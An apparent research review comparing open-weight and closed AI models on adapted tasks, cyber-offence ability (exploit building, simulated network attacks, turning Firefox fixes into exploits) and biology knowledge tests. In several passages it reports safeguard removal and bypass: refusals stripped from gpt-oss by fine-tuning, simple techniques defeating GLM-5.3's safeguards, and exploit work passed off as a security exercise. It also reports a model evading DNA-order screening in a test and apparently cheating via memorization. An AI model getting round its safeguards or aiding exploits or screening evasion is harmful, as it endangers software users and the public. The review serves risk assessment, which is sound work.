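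The protocol helped most on long tasks. Without it, the three best open-weight models lost 0.61 on analyses with many steps, but only 0.14 on tasks that needed a single tool. They could often carry out a step correctly even when they could not work out the whole sequence themselves.

All eight open-weight models were small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines. The largest had 122 billion parameters, so the comparison probably overstates the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. The researchers also ran each model only once per condition, so small differences between models may be noise.

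Zhong and colleagues also let five models write reusable notes from their attempts at half of the tasks. The notes helped much more on those tasks than on new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.726 to 0.976 on the tasks it had attempted but fell from 0.821 to 0.798 on the new ones. GLM-4.7-flash, an open-weight model, gained 0.161 on the attempted tasks and 0.012 on the new ones.

Open-weight models sometimes did better with a stronger model's notes than with their own. GLM-4.7-flash scored 0.363 on new tasks with its own notes and 0.452 with Claude Opus 4.8's. A closed model can thus pass some of its know-how to an open-weight one in a text file, without any training. But Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, did slightly worse with GPT-5.6 Sol's notes than with its own.

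### Documentation, prompts and extra attempts

*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) tested models on writing programs for three versions of Qiskit, a quantum computing toolkit whose commands changed between versions. On average, 54% of the closed models' programs and 31% of the open-weight models' programs ran correctly on the requested version. The open-weight average includes some weak models, such as Llama 4 Scout at 7%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2, reached 50%, compared with 67% for the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.7.

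The researchers then gave each model its own programs that had stopped working on a newer version, together with the error message and notes on what had changed. The closed model Grok 4.20 repaired 59% of its programs, the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B repaired 50%, and Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 31%. These rates are not directly comparable, because each model had different programs to repair. Of Claude's 65 attempts, 51 were for version 1.3, which was harder for every model. For version 2.0, Claude repaired all 14 of its programs and GPT-OSS 120B repaired 12 of 13.

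Prompting had less consistent effects. In *DRAGON*, Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a diagram, a question and the correct answer, and asked them to mark the parts of the diagram that support the answer. They tried three ways of prompting and concluded that closed models do better and that the ranking stays the same across prompting methods.

That conclusion holds for the smaller open-weight models but not for Kimi K2.5, which had the best average on two of the six sets of diagrams. On charts, it averaged 9.5 out of 100, compared with 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt also affected which of the two scored higher. Kimi led by 11.8 to 9.0 when the models answered directly, but Claude led by 9.3 to 8.7 when they checked and revised a first attempt. No model did well, as the best average on any set was 21.8.

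Allowing a model more messages per task can matter as much as giving it better instructions. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 19 open-weight and seven closed models on CTI-REALM, a test of defensive security work. The model reads reports about attacks, searches logs for evidence and writes a rule to detect the attack in future. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task, and a model that uses them all before finishing scores zero, even for stages it has completed.

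At that limit, Kimi K3 scored 0.69, which was 0.01 ahead of the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and well within the margin of error. With up to 300 messages, GLM-5.3-flash led at 0.74, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.72, Grok 4.6 at 0.71 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.69. The GLM-5.3-flash run cost $2 and the Claude run $50. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70 in another run, so Garg and colleagues regard the leading models as level.

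The higher message limit mainly helped models that had been running out. DeepSeek-V4-flash had run out on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. Five of the seven closed models had already finished every task under a lower limit. The comparison did not include any Claude Fable or GPT-6 model, so although open-weight models matched good closed models, they may not match the frontier.

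The scoring rule also affected which group scored higher. In one stage, the model has to identify the attacker's techniques. The benchmark searches everything the model wrote, including its visible reasoning, for the right technique codes and does not penalise wrong ones. When Garg and colleagues instead scored only the techniques named in the finished rule, the median for open-weight models stayed at 0.63, but the median for closed models rose from 0.43 to 0.70.

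The order also reversed in the stage where the model queries the logs. Open-weight models led 0.92 to 0.80 on the benchmark's own measure, which is whether at least two queries found anything. Closed models led 0.96 to 0.84 when Garg and colleagues instead checked whether the model had tested the query it submitted. These scores are medians, so they describe typical models, and the open-weight group included several small ones. The best open-weight and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on every new measure.

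A large open-weight model can also come close to a closed one on a specialised visual task. On *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about videos with poor visibility, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 87.8% of questions correctly and the open-weight Kimi K3 answered 85.4%. The gap ranged from 1.0 percentage point in fog to 3.7 in snow. Kimi K3 did better than two newer closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

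### Which tasks go with a small gap

The table sets out what help each side received in the studies that adapted at least one of them.

| Task | Help for open-weight models | Help for closed models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in papers (Zhang and Zhang) | Fine-tuning | Worked examples, hints | Open-weight far ahead |
| Trading chats (*FinDialogLens*) | Fine-tuning and pipeline | Prompt, or pipeline | Open-weight ahead of the prompt, close to the pipeline |
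| Essay scoring (*When Rubrics Change*) | Fine-tuning | Prompt | Level with GPT-5-mini, behind GPT-5 |
| Suicide risk (*SuiChat-CN*) | Fine-tuning | Prompt | Much smaller gap |
| Decoy placement (Sayed and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Prompt | Open-weight ahead |
| Software test cases (*An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models*) | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Closed ahead |
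| Persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Selected replies | Selected replies | Smaller gap |
| Brain imaging (Zhong and colleagues) | Protocol | Protocol | Closed ahead, smaller score gap |
| Quantum code (Rasyidi and Faiz) | Migration notes | Migration notes | Repair rates not comparable |
| Diagrams (Iyengar and colleagues) | Three prompts | Three prompts | Leader varies by diagram type |
| Detection rules (Garg and colleagues) | More messages | More messages | Best models level |

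Small fine-tuned models do best when the task has a fixed set of possible answers and about a thousand or more training examples closely resemble the new cases. The trading and paper-sorting tasks meet both conditions. Close resemblance may matter a good deal. In the decoy game, the fine-tuned model's advantage over an even spread almost disappeared when the defence had to change.

The gap also tends to be smaller on short tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. In brain imaging, the open-weight models fell much further behind when they had to plan many steps. Writing a detection rule also takes many steps, yet the best open-weight models matched the closed ones. Model size is a likely reason for the difference, because Garg and colleagues included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in their tests on detection rules, while Zhong and colleagues tested no open-weight model above 122 billion parameters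 on brain imaging.

The gap can be large even when a program can check the answers, as it was on the brain-imaging tasks, which were all graded by software. A checker can narrow the gap only if someone uses it to train the model or to choose between attempts. Where a good checker can also produce the answer, as in the decoy game, the user may not need a language model.

Tasks that depend on judgement are harder to assess. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra whether data from Alzheimer's patients and healthy volunteers supported 36 scientific claims. The models' code reproduced every number they reported, but each model agreed with the experts' conclusions only 73% of the time. Fine-tuning for such work would need many expert judgements, which are expensive to collect. This part of the test included no open-weight models, so it doesn't measure the gap between open and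 closed models.

The best-supported finding is that a small fine-tuned model can match or beat a prompted closed model on a narrow task with plenty of training examples. Even that evidence comes mostly from comparisons with older or cheaper closed models, and researchers who propose a fine-tuning method have a reason to choose tasks on which it works. There is much less evidence that adaptation closes the gap when the closed model is adapted to the same extent. In the one study that fine-tuned both kinds of model, the closed model stayed ahead.

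The effect of the task is also hard to separate from the effect of the model. The smallest gaps without fine-tuning came from studies that included large open-weight models such as Kimi K3, while the fine-tuning studies mostly used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. None of the studies fine-tuned an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so they don't show how much a well-funded user could gain by doing so.

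## Open and closed models in cybersecurity

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and build an exploit, which is a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Many attacks then need a long series of steps to reach anything valuable. Open-weight models are good at recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out for them. They have been further behind closed models at building exploits and carrying out long attacks. Most recent estimates of their overall lag in cybersecurity fall between four and seven months.

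### Measurements of the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering a skill such as cryptography or analysing a compiled program. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

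The other test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

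UK AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 6-to-10-month figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the change is due to the choice of models or tasks. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

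CAISI reached a similar figure in the same month. On its combined cyber scale, it found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The gap between the two models looks much wider on the two main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits for 41 known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
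| CTF-Archive (285 hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit, and GLM-5.2 earned well under half as much credit as Mythos Preview. This gap is compatible with a four-month lag because the best closed models improved sharply in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. That improvement would lengthen the lag only later, if open-weight models are slow to match it.

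Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines many cyber benchmarks in the same way as Epoch's general index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index, matched the scores that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The average lag on the general index was four months in early 2026, so open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, although the two figures cover different periods.

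Lyptus Research measured how long a task models can complete, in human working time. It estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The task length for the best models has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one.

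| Source | Open-weight model | Level with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Not published | 6–10 |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
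| Lyptus Research | Open models generally | Closed trend | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 |

For someone without special access to closed models, the usable gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because CAISI's tests left out the closed models' outer filters. The open-weight models' own refusals were only a minor obstacle in testing. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, and the testers asked again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that comparison, but the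 results for GLM-5.3 agree with other testers' findings.

### Later tests: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI released the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than CAISI had found two weeks earlier. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 did not build a complete exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models built one for 20 flaws on average.

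On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

GLM-5.3 followed in August and scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute later supported the size of that improvement, finding that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

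Z.ai's figure of 54.4% is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai's figure combines three rounds and may come from a more favourable set-up. In Anthropic's own tests, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises the result as near parity. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. If the two models are comparable, the forward-looking lag for this ability was 143 days.

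The lag between closed and open-weight models is surprisingly short. UK AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3 largely did so in exploit building, but closed models had improved further by then. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, scores 78.0% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own comparison.

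GLM-5.3 was less impressive on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that each require several dependent stages (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight and a half months before GLM-5.3's weights.

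Epoch AI lists the share of runs that several closed models completed in full on the same benchmark: 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios, so it could not have scored above 23% even if it had succeeded on every run of those three. Assuming Irregular used the same scenarios throughout, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview at long attacks. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's combined index puts it 6 to 7 months behind, while ExploitBench alone suggests a smaller gap.

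The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability Moonshot AI deliberately reduced, is thinner and comes from Moonshot itself. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's exploit-writing ability frank and unusual, but notes that nobody outside could check the figures before the weights were released. Based on Moonshot's early results, Epoch AI's researchers thought the model might still be better than GLM-5.3 at exploit work. Because developers can now adjust a model's hacking ability partly independently of its other abilities, a general capability index is a poor guide to how far open models lag in cybersecurity.

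### Why long attacks show a longer lag

Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.95. On a single step they are 3 percentage points apart. Over 32 steps that all have to succeed, their chances are

0.98³² ≈ 52% and 0.95³² ≈ 19%

The two models would score nearly the same on a test of single skills, but not on a test of the whole attack. Real models can reduce this effect by noticing mistakes and trying again, though weaker models may be less able to do so.

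The other explanation is that one hard step can block every step after it. GLM-5.2's runs on the simulated network seem to fit this explanation better. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. If small errors had been building up, it should have fallen behind gradually. When tasks are separate, a model that lacks one skill fails only the tasks that need it, but in a chain it also misses every later step, including those it could have done.

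UK AISI says it cannot tell from its data whether models stall because they lack the security skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long plan. It also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because there are only a few networks. A network with its hardest obstacle at step 25 might have produced a shorter lag.

Both kinds of test provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended targets. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access. Kimi K3's one complete run shows that it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

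### What cheaper attempts can make up for

Open-weight models cost less to run, so an attacker on a fixed budget can make more attempts. UK AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices.

| Pair of models | One 100-million-token network run | Average task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

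The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time. The cheaper model saves money on those tasks, but extra attempts help only with tasks that the open-weight model sometimes fails. If the price ratio were the same for such tasks, GLM-5.2 could make about 2.5 attempts for the price of one by Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro could make about 45 for the price of one by Claude Opus 4.5.

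Suppose the closed model succeeds in 30% of attempts and attempts are independent. For the same money, GLM-5.2 needs a success rate of about 13% to have an equal chance of succeeding at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needs only 0.8%. A very cheap model can therefore be better value even if its success rate per attempt is much lower.

Repeated runs help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. One run by Claude Opus 4.5 on the simulated network costs as much as 71 by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the extra runs won't help if DeepSeek V4 Pro always stalls at the same step. Kimi K3 completed one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, it needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a closed model that succeeds 70% of the time needs two. The 10% estimate is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over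 40%.

Giving a model more tokens per attempt can also greatly improve its performance. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex handled 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the usual doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the lag between open and closed models. An open-weight model that uses tokens equally well might therefore catch up with a closed model on a small budget. However, GPT-5.3 Codex is itself closed, and its users can also buy more tokens.

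More time helped GLM-5.3 much less on hard exploits. Having six hours instead of two raised its ExploitGym total only from 105 tasks to 130, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The best closed model's two-hour total was 216.

A low price per attempt helps an attacker most with finding flaws and building exploits in private. Someone studying software on their own computer can fail many times without anyone noticing. On a company's live network, each failure may set off an alarm, and the defenders may block the way in before the next attempt.

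### AISLE's experiment

The most cited argument that the closed models' lead matters little came in April 2026 from AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and repairing software flaws. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, limited it to selected organisations, and presented several newly discovered flaws as examples of what it could do. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing two of those flaws to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. The models had no tools and could not run any code.

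In the easier test, all eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort then told models about the protections the software lacked and asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their answers earned grades from B to A. When asked how to get round one practical obstacle, none found the solution Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested alternatives, but nobody tested them.

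The harder test was a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained most of it, and the other six models did worse. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort also included a short piece of Java that looks vulnerable but is safe. Of the more than 25 models tested on it, several small open-weight models got it right while much larger closed ones failed. Fort calls this close to inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. One snippet is weak evidence for that, particularly since gpt-oss-20b passed and the larger gpt-oss-120b failed. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and some newer closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, now pass.

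Fort argues from these results that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". On this view, a company with a good scaffold and security expertise can run cheap models over all of its code, and this coverage makes up for the models' lower intelligence.

### Criticisms and replies

The obvious objection is that the models received the function that contained the flaw, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a large body of code. Some prompts also hinted at what to look for. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully automatic scan, but replies that a good scaffold narrows the search, as both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not include such a scaffold, so it does not show that small models can narrow the search.

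Chase Brower raised a different problem on X. When Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, the model still reported a flaw. Fort reran the test on both versions and got much less favorable results.

| Model | Found the flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
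| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last three models called the code vulnerable whether or not the flaw was there, so their success in the original FreeBSD test is no evidence that they can tell flawed code from sound code. They did describe the flaw correctly, which a program that always answered "vulnerable" could not do. But anyone scanning previously unexamined code would have to check every such description.

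False alarms matter more when real flaws are rare. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a model finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, only about one in eleven of its reports will be correct. Twelve of the 18 runs on the repaired FreeBSD code gave the wrong answer, though a freshly repaired function is probably harder to judge than ordinary code.

Fort answers that the surrounding system matters because it has to filter out such mistakes. AISLE has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which is some evidence that such a system can work. But AISLE used a range of models for that work, including Anthropic's, so its record does not show what the small ones contributed. The company also claimed in June, as Axios reported, that its agents already outperformed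 Mythos in several tests, but that claim does not show what the small models contributed either.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes the sudden improvement in AI's ability to find flaws to both much more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering their output.

Memorization can also inflate scores on tests of flaw-finding, because a model that has memorized the original code can detect what has changed. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3's memorization of the code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This is less of a problem for AISLE's experiment, because the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws had been in the original code for decades, so memorizing the code would not reveal them.

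### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AISLE tested mainly whether models could recognise flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because many of the older benchmarks were too easy to reveal one.

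The evidence is ambiguous on whether Mythos Preview is better than older models at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a file-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

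Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Most of AISLE's small models lacked these abilities on the repaired code. A model that can build a working exploit also proves that the flaw is real, so nobody has to spend time checking it. An open-weight model that is good at building exploits is therefore more useful for finding flaws, to both attackers and defenders.

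AISLE was probably right that cheap open-weight models could do much of the analysis once someone had narrowed the search. Its results do not support the stronger claim that the choice of model hardly matters, especially for attackers. Fort concedes that exploitation may depend more on frontier models, but considers it less relevant to defence. Exploitation is highly relevant to access controls, however, because an attacker needs a working exploit, not just a list of suspected flaws.

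### From published fixes to working exploits

By October 2026, an open-weight model could build such exploits against a major browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, so anyone who understands a fix during this "patch gap" knows about a flaw that users still have. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the gap.

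The model received a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that version's release. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes were security fixes. After an initial instruction, it had no human help. It succeeded if it produced a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page.

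GLM-5.3 managed this for all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and a realistic test environment. Someone starting from scratch would pay more than $1,000 for the first exploit, though perhaps much less than Epoch AI did, and could then repeat the process cheaply for each new release.

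The six successes were also not independent. Against the most recent versions, the model needed the same additional, unpublished flaw each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Later attempts should therefore be harder, at least until another such flaw is found. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google Chrome, all of which failed. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

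Closed models had done comparable work earlier. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3's six out of six does not make it the better model, because it could choose the most promising fix for each version, while Mythos Preview's 18 Firefox attempts each concerned a particular fix. Mythos Preview also had to gain the ability to run code, which is harder than taking a file.

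Programmes that give defenders early access to strong models help them find and repair more flaws, but every repair that becomes public before it ships may also show attackers where to look. Users cannot solve this by installing updates promptly, because in the study GLM-5.3 attacked the newest version available. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, to move them from testing to release faster, and to avoid repairing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

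Firefox and Chrome both now release updates every week, which may still be too slow. Suppose developers publish fixes evenly through the week and each update includes every fix published since the last one. An attacker who needs 48 hours to turn a published fix into an exploit would finish before the update for about 71% of fixes, and one who needs 12 hours would do so for 93%. Daily updates would reduce those shares to zero and 50%. Real delays are longer, since many fixes go through testing first and users take time to install updates.

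Companies that don't publish their source code are less exposed for now. Mythos Preview's results on Windows show that this protection is weakening, but Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can get similar results.

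## Open and closed models in biology

Testers can run a model's software exploit to see whether it works. Biology has no safe equivalent, because the full test would mean making a weapon. Researchers instead measure what models know, whether they answer dangerous questions, and whether they help untrained people with safer work. Open-weight models now score well above human experts on the knowledge tests. Their lag behind closed models, in months, is much less certain in biology than in cybersecurity.

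Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers did this although nobody had shown that such help would work in practice.

### What the tests measure

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, wrote many of the standard tests. In three of them, each question lists between four and ten statements about biology or laboratory work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that a model gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. If it judges each statement correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a question with n statements right is

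qⁿ

With seven statements, a probability of 0.85 of judging each one correctly gives a score of 32%, and a probability of 0.93 gives 60%. A model can therefore score almost twice as high as an expert while judging only slightly more of the statements correctly.

Other tests give a model software tools and a longer task, such as designing pieces of DNA. These are closer to real work but still take place entirely on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can solve some tests based on genetic sequences using simple statistical patterns, so a high score may not reflect biological skill. It also says that a low score cannot prove that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

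### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then trained it further to answer biology questions using a web browser.

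They compared the adapted gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four SecureBio tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so the SecureBio results suggest that the open-weight model lagged the closed one by a little under four months.

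Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so the training may have added little biological skill. The adapted model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and a majority vote over many answers did not help. A parallel attempt to improve its hacking achieved very little, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests.

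OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the adapted model did not reach the company's "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's o3 was also below that level, but the company was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The adapted model was therefore further behind the most capable closed models than the comparison with o3 suggests.

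Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but they did not fine-tune those models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the others. Correcting for this would support OpenAI's view that releasing it would add little risk.

Newer open and closed models have since overtaken those in the comparison. In CAISI's general tests, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which came out eight months after o3. Yet according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The best published worst-case estimate is therefore for a model well over a year old.

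### What newer open-weight models know

In November 2026, Reflection AI compared its new open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. The expert scores in the table are SecureBio's reference values. For most of the tests, SecureBio gave experts questions that matched their specialities.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
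| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |

All 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the expert score on the pathogen test, and the top five were within one point of each other. The models differed more when they had to carry out a task. One exercise in *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2% on it and Beam 27.9%. Counting only the best of three attempts raised Beam's score to 51.6%, so repeated sampling can matter in biology too. The exercise had only ten cases, other models graded the answers, and nobody ordered any DNA.

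Reflection AI tested no closed models, so its results do not show how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found it at or near the top on its knowledge tests, but that ranking does not show the size of the lag either. SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index and could in principle be used to estimate the lag.

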